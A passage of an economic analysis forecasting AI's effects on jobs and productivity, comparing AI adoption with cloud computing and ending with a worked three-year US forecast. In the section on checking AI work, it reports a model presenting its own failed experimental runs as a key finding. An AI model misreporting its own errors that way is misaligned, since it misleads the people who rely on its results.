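Larger firms expected larger cuts. Among firms investing in AI, those with ten times as many employees expected employment growth in 2026 to be about 0.7 percentage points lower. Small firms expected slight increases. But in the Census data, firms of all sizes gave similar answers, perhaps because they reported only the direction of past changes.

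Executives also expected the mix of jobs to change more than the total. They expected routine clerical jobs to fall by 2.2 percentage points as a share of their workforce by 2028, and skilled technical jobs to rise by 1.35 points. The expected clerical losses were mostly at large firms, while small firms accounted for more of the offsetting gains. Many clerical workers may therefore have to change employer as well as occupation.

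These forecasts deserve some scepticism, because firms have expected more change than they later reported. In the first Census round, about 5% of AI users reported an AI-related change in employment, and 12% expected one in the near future. Two years later, 4.3% reported a change, although AI users were a much broader group by then. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* describes a similar gap in its own surveys. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. In that same year, 39% expected a reduction over the following year.

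A forecaster could therefore include a case in which job losses are half of what executives predict. But halving the prediction may understate the losses. S&P Global found that the share of firms reporting fewer employees because of AI over the past year exceeded the share reporting more by 5 percentage points, while firms expected a gap of only 2 points for 2026.

Firms' answers about AI may also partly reflect how their business is going. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) uses a survey by ZEW, a German economic research institute. Firms whose revenue had fallen and was likely to fall again were more than twice as likely to expect AI to substantially reduce their entry-level hiring. Differences in size and sector did not explain this. Struggling firms may have turned to AI to save money, or blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

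### Payroll and administrative records

Researchers who use employment records don't have to rely on managers' explanations, but they do have to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed. Two well-known studies that use these records seem to disagree.

Yotzov and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found near-zero effects of AI chatbots on earnings and employment in Denmark as of 2024, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces. Brynjolfsson and co-authors (2025) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, and found that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations by 16%. Exposed occupations are those in which language models could do many of the tasks.

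The 16% is a relative decline in employment. It compares young workers in the most exposed jobs with others at the same firms, after allowing for anything that affected the whole firm. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by only about 8% (1.10 × 0.84 = 0.92). The estimate does not show that firms dismissed 16% of their young staff, and much of the difference could come from hiring fewer people.

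A loss of this size could also leave total employment almost unchanged. If workers aged 22 to 25 are 8% of the workforce and a fifth of them have highly exposed jobs, a 16% fall in those jobs would reduce total employment by about 0.26%, even if no other group gained. A study that averages over all workers at a workplace could easily miss the loss.

The American study's data did not show which firms used AI, so it compared occupations instead. Anything else that reduced demand for young programmers in particular could therefore look like an effect of AI. The measures of exposure to AI are also uncertain. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) cites a comparison of seven measures in which computer programmers ranked in the 99th percentile on one and the 88th on another. It also cites an analysis of Claude conversations that found meaningful use in only 33%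 of computer and mathematical tasks, although models could in theory do 94%.

The Danish data also stop in 2024. The Danish and American results contradict each other only if one assumes that AI affects every group of workers in the same way. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review of the empirical work, found little evidence of economy-wide job loss, and the effects it did find were mostly among entry-level workers in exposed occupations. A Federal Reserve (2026) note on job postings concluded that if AI had greatly reduced demand in some occupations, firms had so far offset this by advertising other jobs.

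Studies of employees leave out freelancers, whom firms can replace without changing their own headcount. Teutloff and others (2025), cited by Yotzov and colleagues, found that after ChatGPT's release, demand for writing and translation tasks on online freelance platforms fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. This is some of the clearest evidence of AI both replacing work and creating it, but freelance platforms are a small and unusual market where customers can stop buying immediately.

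Better survey data on hiring may come soon. According to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), the Bureau plans to regularly ask firms that use AI how it affects their total number of employees, and to add a question about new employees. The second question would help show whether firms are cutting jobs or just not filling them.

### Growth at firms that pay for AI

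Kharazian and colleagues tried to identify which firms use AI from the spending records of Ramp, a company that processes other firms' card payments and bills. They matched these records with headcounts that Revelio Labs estimates from online professional profiles. Two of the three authors work at Ramp and the third at Revelio Labs, and both companies have a commercial interest in showing that their data are useful. Ramp's customers are also not typical American firms.

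The study covers 21,559 firms between January 2021 and February 2026. A firm counts as an adopter from the start of the first three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 a month on AI. The researchers compared adopters with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later would. Over the 24 months after adoption, the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee had on average 10.2% higher headcount than they would otherwise have had, and 12% higher entry-level headcount. The other two-thirds showed no significant change in either.

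Selection is a serious problem. Before adopting, 34% of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire people in the same few months. Comparing it with later adopters doesn't fully solve this, because they may not have raised their money yet. The researchers checked eleven months before adoption, and in three of them headcount at the heavy spenders already differed significantly from the comparison group's. Chance alone would usually produce no such months or one. By the end of the second year, the estimated gain in headcount reaches 57%, which is hard to attribute to initial spending of $34 per employee a month.

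That outlay comes to only about $400 a year, while the Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that American firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025. The Atlanta Fed's figure may cover more kinds of spending, but "high-intensity" in the Ramp study means heavy spending only compared with Ramp's other customers.

The headline 12% gain also covers few workers. The heavy spenders had 27 employees on average, compared with 193 at the other adopters, so they employed about 5% of workers at adopting firms. At the other adopters, the entry-level share of staff fell by half a percentage point. The result for most workers at adopting firms is therefore closer to the payroll study's than the 12% gain suggests.

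The Ramp study is still useful evidence against the claim that adopting AI quickly leads to widespread job cuts, since neither group's total headcount fell significantly. It should not be used to estimate how many jobs AI creates.

### Which of cloud's effects carry over

The job growth at young cloud adopters probably carries over to AI to some extent. Like cloud, AI is available by subscription, so a new firm can use it without a large investment. Small firms' expectations and the growth of the heavy spenders in the Ramp data also suggest a positive effect, though small firms are not always young. But the small firms surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to raise their employment by only a fraction of a percent, far below the British estimates for young cloud adopters. Forecasters should therefore use cloud adoption to predict the direction of AI's effect, but estimate its size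 from AI data.

Total employment also changed little in the early stages of both cloud and AI adoption, but this is weak evidence about AI's later effects. Most firms began with simple uses of cloud, and most AI adopters now use AI in only a few functions, so employment would look much the same at this stage whether AI eventually replaced many workers or hardly any. Baslandze and colleagues point out that even the expected loss of 502,000 American jobs would be hard to detect in national statistics.

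Cloud computing directly displaced mainly people who looked after computers, but AI will displace people in a wider range of jobs. At the average firm in Baslandze and colleagues' sample, 19% of staff do routine clerical work and another 25% do technical work. If AI removed one clerical job in twenty, the firm would lose about 1% of its staff, as many as if cloud had removed every server job in the earlier example. An analyst should therefore estimate displacement from the share of staff in each exposed occupation, and use cloud only to judge how far growth at adopting firms might offset the losses.

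## Finding where the comparison with AI fails

AI differs from cloud computing in what it does, how it reaches firms and how fast it improves. Some of these differences are reasons to raise a forecast based on cloud, some to lower it, and some only to widen its range. Forecasts of how quickly firms adopt AI can also need different adjustments from forecasts of how it affects the firms that adopt it.

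### Cheaper computing and automated tasks

Cloud computing mainly made computing cheaper. A firm where IT is 5% of costs could cut its costs by at most 5%, even if its IT were free. AI can reduce the cost of labour, which is far larger. At a firm where wages are 60% of costs, a tool that saved a tenth of staff time would cut costs by 6%.

Scaling up cloud's effect by the ratio of labour costs to IT costs would be wrong. That ratio is twelve, so a gain of 5% to 15% per adopter would become 60% to 180%. Cloud's measured gains are larger than savings on computing could explain, so they must have come mostly from other changes at the firm, or from selection. Nothing suggests that those changes would be twelve times as large with AI.

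AI can be applied to many kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video and data analysis. Human judges found the best agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of projects. According to The Decoder, the index has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or about $600 each.

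A freelance project is easier to hand over to AI than a job, because someone has already defined the work and nobody has to coordinate it with colleagues. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) gives the example of the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models yet has 55% more radiologists than it used to. AI's wider range of uses is therefore a good reason to raise the top of the productivity forecast, but a weak reason to raise the middle while most firms that use AI report little effect. For jobs, it widens the forecast in both directions.

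### Cloud as a route to AI

Firms tend to adopt digital technologies in a certain order. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas and colleagues, 2020) used a Census Bureau survey of more than 850,000 firms and found that most firms that used AI also used more common technologies such as cloud computing and digital records. An OECD study, *A portrait of AI adopters across countries* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2023), found that firms with IT skills, fast connections and other digital technologies were more likely to use AI. These assets also seemed to explain much of AI users' productivity advantage.

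Neither study shows that adopting cloud causes firms to adopt AI, since a capable IT department would make both more likely. But there are practical reasons to expect some effect. A firm whose records are already online can connect an AI tool to them without first moving the data, and it can often buy the tool from its existing provider.

The head start AI gets from existing cloud use is a reason to expect it to spread faster than cloud did. Only a forecast based on cloud's pace needs to be adjusted for this, because AI's measured pace already includes the effect. Extrapolating the European AI figures and then adding something for existing cloud use would count the same advantage twice.

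The head start could also run out. In 2025, 52.7% of EU firms paid for cloud services and 20.0% used AI, so at most 38% of cloud users were using AI. If AI required cloud, it could not spread beyond 53% of firms until more of them moved to the cloud. In practice, firms can use AI without paying for cloud services, since anyone with a browser can use a chatbot. A paid chatbot is also software rented over the internet, so a firm's first AI subscription may make it a cloud user too. Simple uses of AI will probably spread well beyond today's cloud users, with uses that draw on a firm's own data spreading more slowly.

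### Staff who start before the company decides

Management has to decide to move a company's servers to the cloud, but an employee can start using a chatbot on their own. In the Census Bureau's survey, 23% of businesses had employees who used AI in their tasks but only 18% used it in any business function, so at least a fifth of the businesses whose employees used AI did not report using it in a business function.

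When employees start using AI tools on their own, first use comes faster, but the early gains per firm are probably smaller. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may use the time to do more work or to rest. A manager who does not know about the tool cannot reorganise the department around it. In an interview with O'Reilly, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the speed of adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models, which is a different process from technical progress.

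Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, makes a similar point about individuals in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), arguing that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". A forecaster who starts from cloud should raise the early adoption rate for this reason, but lower the average gain per adopter for the first few years. The two changes partly cancel when the rate is multiplied by the gain.

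### New abilities instead of lower prices

Cloud computing mainly got cheaper, while AI models gain new abilities within months. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI models operate a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as its predecessor. The two rounds may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest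 that progress can be uneven, even between leading models.

Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, where models trained to reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three consist mainly of programming and mathematics. The fourth, a set of machine-learning problems that models had to solve in five attempts without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before progress sped up on the others.

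The Remote Labor Index offers some evidence that AI is also improving at work that no program can check, such as making a video that a client would accept. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. In log-odds, that is an increase of 3.0 a year, about six times the pace at which firms have recently adopted AI. At that pace, the success rate would pass 50% in another seven months, though this extrapolation shouldn't be taken literally, partly because it uses only two points and the newer agents also had better supporting software. With progress so much faster than adoption, the tool a firm adopts this year can do much more a year later, before the firm has changed anything.

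Spending also suggests that use is deepening. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. The share of EU firms using AI rose only 1.5-fold in 2025. Much of the revenue comes from consumers and from AI companies' heaviest customers, so the average firm's use has grown less than the revenue figures imply.

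Estimates of the gain per adopter based on cloud computing therefore need an upward adjustment that grows with time. The adjustment should be small for the first year or two. By the fifth year, a gain estimated from today's models could be far too low, or roughly right if the new abilities are in tasks that few firms need. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, point out that for many tasks the best model is already not worth its price.

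### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike rented servers, AI models now do part of the work of building their successors, so AI could improve at an increasing rate.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring this effect. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates, mainly from an index of benchmark scores, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

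Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

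OpenAI's evidence concerns individual tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That average combines very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users.

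A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. Suppose each accounts for half of progress and only the second speeds up. If m is the speed-up in finding better methods, then

overall speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × m

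For the overall speed to be 2, m, the speed of finding better methods, has to be 3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally in a standard production function, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get 3² = 9 times as much done. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, but raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

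This calculation magnifies any error in the starting figure. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, as METR found with all developers included, m is 1.8 and researchers are only about 3 times as productive. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though he noted that some colleagues disagreed.

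Faster research does not speed up everything that follows. Suppose a new ability is two years of research away and firms then need four years to learn to use it well, as they did with rented machines. Doubling the pace of research would shorten the wait from six years to five. The feedback therefore justifies raising a forecast for the next few years modestly and raising the top of its range much more. It matters far more over a decade, because the gains could compound and AI might eventually help firms reorganise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure, which is another reason to widen the range.

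### Checking the work and finding the capacity

A firm soon notices when a rented server stops running, but an AI model can produce a wrong answer that looks right, so someone has to check it. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues say that all the tested outputs would have been rejected or revised if a person had submitted them.

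How long a task takes with AI depends on how often the AI succeeds. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking the AI's attempt takes 45 minutes. If the attempt fails, the person still has to do the whole task.

| Success rate | Expected time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 180 minutes | None |
| 46% | 142 minutes | 21% |
| 79% | 83 minutes | 54% |

The success rates come from OpenAI's report, but the task and the checking time are invented. AI saves time only if its success rate exceeds the checking time as a share of the time the task would take without AI, which is 25% here. AI would save more time than the table shows if a person could repair some of its failed attempts. An error that the checker misses could waste more time than the whole task would take without AI.

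Once a model is reliable enough that nobody has to check every result, the saving jumps. Epoch removed the task of making basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The need for checking lowers the forecast for the next few years, but the gains may arrive in bursts as models become this reliable at one task after another, in which case cloud's smooth learning curve would be a poor guide to their timing.

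Computing capacity is another limit. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates how much work the world's AI chips could do for agents, and predicts that growth will slow. At the 4.6-fold pace, capacity per firm would triple in a year if the number of firms using AI grew about 1.5-fold. But agents use far more computing than chatbots. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI in a day, about 17 times what the average American firm spent per employee in all of 2025.

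AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than computing capacity. Scarce computing could explain this, but so could customers switching to more expensive models. A capacity shortage probably won't stop firms from starting to use AI, but it could keep prices high enough to limit how much of their work they give to agents. The forecast should therefore allow for firms' depth of use to grow more slowly than AI's abilities.

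### Ordinary diffusion or a break with the past

Whether cloud is a useful comparison depends partly on a wider disagreement about AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for gradual change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing new methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

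Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that better models do not remove the slowest step. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They propose studying how to make trials faster, rather than assuming that AI will make them unnecessary or that nothing can change. They also describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

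The AI Futures Project, the research group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. It expects the resulting models to make present arguments about AI's limits irrelevant. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

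Much of the disagreement is about where AI progress comes from. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that in *AI 2027* a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, researchers learn what to improve from people using AI in the real world, so slow adoption also slows invention. If laboratory work alone is enough for progress, a long learning curve at ordinary firms delays AI's benefits without slowing its development.

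In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that the framework applies unless a discontinuity occurs, such as self-improving AI. He still doubts that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. So both sides agree on what might make the comparison with past technologies fail, but disagree about how likely it is and how quickly it would affect other firms.

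Firms' experience so far suggests that change will be gradual over the next few years. Models have improved enormously since 2023, yet most firms that use AI report no change in employment, and few have reorganised around it. This is weaker evidence against a sudden change later, because self-improving AI would look ordinary from outside until shortly before it had large effects. METR's results make that possibility harder to dismiss, but they measure progress inside one company, not its effect on productivity elsewhere.

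A forecaster can use the cloud-based estimate for the case where no break occurs, and separately judge the chance of a break, which grows with the length of the forecast. Averaging the two cases into a single number would hide the fact that cloud's record contains no information about how large the effects of a break would be. A useful early sign of a break would be if firms that adopt AI in 2027 gain more in their first year than firms that adopted it in 2024 did in theirs, after a similar amount of reorganisation. That would suggest better models can replace some of the slow work inside firms.

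### Other technologies as the reference class

Even if AI follows the pattern of past technologies, cloud is only one of several it could be compared with. Economists have studied some of the others for longer. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that electric motors supplied just over half of the mechanical power in American factories by the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. Productivity surged only then, mostly in expanding industries that could build new factories designed for electricity.

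The more recent cases involve office work. By 1997, about half of American workers used a computer at work, according to Census Bureau household surveys. In *Computing Inequality* (1998), Autor, Katz and Krueger linked the spread of computers to rising demand for college graduates. Pew Research Center surveys show that home broadband reached half of American adults in about 2007. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) found that broadband made skilled workers at Norwegian firms more productive and replaced some of the routine work done by unskilled workers.

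Business-planning software, which links a firm's accounts, stock and orders, has spread more slowly. About 43% of EU firms used it in 2023, according to Eurostat, three decades after the German company SAP launched the best-known version for networks of small computers. Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, found that productivity dipped soon after firms installed such software, but lacked the data to follow the recovery.

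The last column of the table counts the same number of years from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Technology, starting year and measure | Years to 50% | Delay before productivity gains | Who gained | When AI would reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, US, 1882; share of factory power | About 40 | About 40 years | Industries building new factories | About 2062 |
| Personal computers, US, 1981; share of workers | About 16 | About 14 years, nationally | College graduates | About 2038 |
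| Broadband, US, about 1996; share of adults at home | About 11 | A few years, at Norwegian firms | Skilled workers | About 2033 |
| Business-planning software, EU, 1992; share of firms | More than 31 | A dip first, then unknown | Already productive firms | After 2053 |
| Cloud, EU, 2006; share of firms | About 18 | No clear national gain yet | Young firms | About 2040 |

The dates in the last column span at least 29 years, and all of them are already too late for simple use of AI. The share of Finnish firms using AI passed 50% in 2026, and the share for the EU as a whole would do so in about 2028 at its recent pace. An analyst forecasting how many firms will use AI at all should therefore rely on figures for AI itself.

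The slow cases are more useful for judging how deeply firms use a technology. The electricity figure measures the share of factories' power that came from electricity, a much stricter test than whether a factory had any electric lights. The equivalent for AI would be the share of a firm's work that AI does, which nobody has tracked for long.

The choice of class changes a productivity forecast even more than an adoption forecast. With 2022 again as the starting year, the history of broadband suggests that gains at firms should be visible before 2030, while that of personal computers suggests a national rise in about 2036 and that of electricity suggests one in the early 2060s. Broadband is the better guide for AI tools that fit into existing work, because firms did not have to rebuild anything to use it. Electricity and personal computers are better guides for uses that require firms to reorganise.

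Earlier technologies were partly alike in who gained from them. New factories gained most from electricity and young firms gained most from cloud computing, perhaps because neither had to change old ways of working. This pattern is the most likely to carry over to AI. The advantage that computers and broadband gave to skilled workers is less likely to carry over intact, since AI can do some of those workers' tasks.

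## Working through a forecast for AI

The forecast below covers the United States from the end of 2025 to the end of 2028. It estimates how much AI adds to output per worker, beyond growth from other sources. Some inputs come from the record of cloud computing, some from data on AI, and a few are guesses. Readers who disagree with a number can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### Step 1: adoption

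Around the end of 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The forecast starts from the weighted figure, whose log-odds are ln(0.32/0.68) = −0.75. Adding three years of growth to the log-odds and converting back with p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) gives the forecast adoption rate for the end of 2028.

| Case | Rise in log-odds per year | Log-odds, end of 2028 | Share of employment at adopting firms |
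|---|---|---|---|
| Low: cloud's pace in the EU | 0.15 | −0.30 | 42% |
| Middle: AI's recent pace | 0.5 | 0.75 | 68% |
| High: Finland's pace in the past year | 0.7 | 1.35 | 79% |

The high case is plausible. In Willison's chart, AI use at American firms with 250 or more employees also grew at about 0.7 a year between February and October 2026.

The low case already looks too slow for 2026. The unweighted adoption rate in Kent Applied's copy of the Census figures was 24.6% in early October, compared with about 19% if AI had spread at cloud's pace. Adoption could still slow sharply if it has a low ceiling. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, it was already 60% to 70%, weighted by employment, and nobody knows how much higher it will go.

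Firms' own plans cover too short a period to settle the question, though they have become more accurate. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that compared firms' expected use of AI with their actual use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025, their expectations were only about a percentage point too low.

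### Step 2: the gain per adopter

The middle value is a 6% gain in output per worker. The plain German regression found 6% in manufacturing, and the plain British estimates for sales and employment imply about 7%. The high value is 15%, close to the direct British estimate for sales per worker. The low value of 2% is halfway between zero, which would mean that selection explains everything, and the statistically insignificant 4% that Niebel and Schomburg's industry data imply for full adoption.

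DeStefano and colleagues' much larger estimates for young British firms are unsuitable for this forecast. The estimates of 155% for employment and 180% for sales measure growth in size among firms that adopted the cloud because fibre arrived, and a firm that doubles both its sales and its staff is no more productive than before. The estimate of 130% for sales per worker does measure productivity, but it is inconsistent with the other two. In the middle case, firms employing another 36% of workers adopt AI by the end of 2028. If each became 130% more productive, national productivity would rise by an implausible 47% in three years.

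### Step 3: timing

Firms gain gradually after they adopt. In Brand and colleagues' learning curve for rented machines, firms had made 75% of their eventual improvement after one year, about 87% after two, 92% after three and all of it after four.

The forecast assumes that the gain from AI starts at zero and builds up in the same proportions. That timing comes from a measure of wasted computing. Sales staff may not learn to use a language model as quickly as engineers learn to switch off idle servers.

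The next table applies the curve to each year's adopters in the middle case, assuming they start mid-year on average. The employment-weighted series is too short to show when earlier adopters started, so the figures before 2025 come from extending the pace of 0.5 backwards. The last two columns show each group's share of employment multiplied by the proportion of the gain it has reached. The total of each column is the "experienced share".

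| Year of adoption | Share of employment | Gain reached by end of 2025 | Gain reached by end of 2028 | Experienced share, 2025 | Experienced share, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 9.5% | 100% | 100% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2023 | 5.3% | 90% | 100% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 2024 | 7.4% | 81% | 100% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| 2025 | 9.8% | 38% | 96% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| 2026 | 11.7% | – | 90% | – | 10.5% |
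| 2027 | 12.4% | – | 81% | – | 10.1% |
| 2028 | 11.7% | – | 38% | – | 4.4% |
| Total | 67.8% | | | 24.0% | 56.6% |

Firms that adopted before 2026 account for almost a quarter of the increase, because many of them had only just started.

The forecast is still slightly too low because it treats 6% as the final gain. The cloud studies averaged over firms at every stage, including recent adopters, so their estimates already include some delay.

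### Step 4: the cost of reorganising

The middle case assumes that each adopter loses 2% of its output to reorganisation during its first two years, in line with McElheran and colleagues' estimate for American factories. At the end of 2028, this loss applies to those that adopted in 2027 and 2028, which account for 24.1% of employment, so it lowers national output per worker by 0.5%.

That calculation assumes the cost was close to zero in 2025, which is fairly safe because 64% of AI users in the Census survey had changed nothing about their business to use it. A forecaster who thinks firms already had this cost in 2025 should subtract only the increase, which is about 0.1%. The other two cases use costs of 4% and zero.

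### Step 5: differences between AI and cloud

AI's new abilities should raise the gain per adopter by 2028, but adopters gain less when they have to check its work or use it without reorganising. No study determines the net effect, so the forecast assumes that the gain per adopter is multiplied by 1 in the low case, where these effects cancel out, by 1.25 in the middle case and by 2 in the high case.

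The multiplier applies to all adopters because every subscriber gets the new model, regardless of when it signed up. Adoption needs no such adjustment in the middle case because the pace of 0.5 comes from data on AI itself.

The whole forecast is then:

added output per worker = g × (m × E₂₀₂₈ − E₂₀₂₅) − c × R

Here g is the gain per adopter, m the multiplier, E the experienced share in each year, c the cost of reorganising, and R the share of employment at firms that adopted in the last two years. In the middle case:

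6% × (1.25 × 56.6% − 24.0%) − 2% × 24.1% = 2.8% − 0.5% = 2.3%

That is about 0.8 percentage points a year.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input | Low, middle and high values | Total over three years, low | Total over three years, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per adopter | 2%, 6%, 15% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Multiplier for 2028 | 1, 1.25, 2 | 1.5% | 4.9% |
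| Pace of adoption, log-odds per year | 0.15, 0.5, 0.7 | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Cost of reorganising | 4%, 2%, none | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Time to learn | 8 years, 4 years, none | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| All five at once | | 0.0% | 19% |

The forecast depends far more on the gain per adopter than on anything else. Even the difference between cloud's pace of adoption and Finland's changes the total by only 1.6 points, although adoption gets most of the public attention because new survey figures come out every two weeks. The speed at which firms learn hardly matters over three years, because slower learning means newer adopters contribute less by 2028 but older ones have more of their gains still to come.

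The bottom row is too wide to use as a range, since all five inputs are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. A common rule for independent errors is to square the amount by which each input alone shifts the total from its middle value, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a range from 0% to about 7% over three years, or up to 2.4 points a year. The rule is only approximate here because the inputs are multiplied together.

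As a rough test of the forecast, a 6% gain per adopter would mean that AI added about 1% to American productivity between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. But nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. Most of them used AI themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Either the gains were too small for managers to notice, or 6% is too high for AI as firms have used it so far. The executives' answers and the selection problem are both reasons to put more weight on the lower half of the range.

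### Published forecasts

Other economists have mostly forecast a full decade, and their results differ by a factor of about thirty even where they use the same formula. The best-known low estimate is Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reached a high estimate by measuring how much the work of consultants, data analysts and managers improved with better models, then extrapolating the trend. Between them are an OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), and an estimate by Aghion and Bunel (2024). *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) includes Aghion and Bunel's estimate in a survey of forecasts, and its own model has a deliberately cautious case in which AI resembles earlier information technology.

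| Forecast | Measure | As published | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI worsens climate change*, cautious case | TFP | 0.265% over a decade | 0.03 |
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.53% or 0.66% over a decade | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | Productivity at their own firms | 1.4% over three years | 0.5 |
| OECD | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 0.9 points a year | 0.4 to 0.9 |
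| Worked forecast, middle case | Labour productivity | 2.3% over three years | 0.8 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.68 to 1.3 points a year | 0.68 to 1.3 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | Productivity | 20% over a decade | 1.8 |

A rise in total factor productivity (TFP) usually leads firms to invest more, so labour productivity rises by more than TFP. In the OECD's forecast, a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year becomes a labour productivity gain of 0.4 to 0.9 points.

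Acemoglu and *Scaling Laws* both rely on Hulten's theorem. It states that a small cost saving in one activity raises national productivity by the size of the saving multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. Both start from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks. Acemoglu assumed that automating only 23% of those would be profitable within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of tasks, and that the average total saving on them would be 14.4%:

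4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

*Scaling Laws* applied no test of profitability. It multiplied the full 19.9% by a productivity boost of 175.1% and by labour's 57% share of costs:

19.9% × 175.1% × 57% = 20%

Of the thirtyfold gap, a factor of about 4 comes from profitability and a factor of about 7 from the gain per task.

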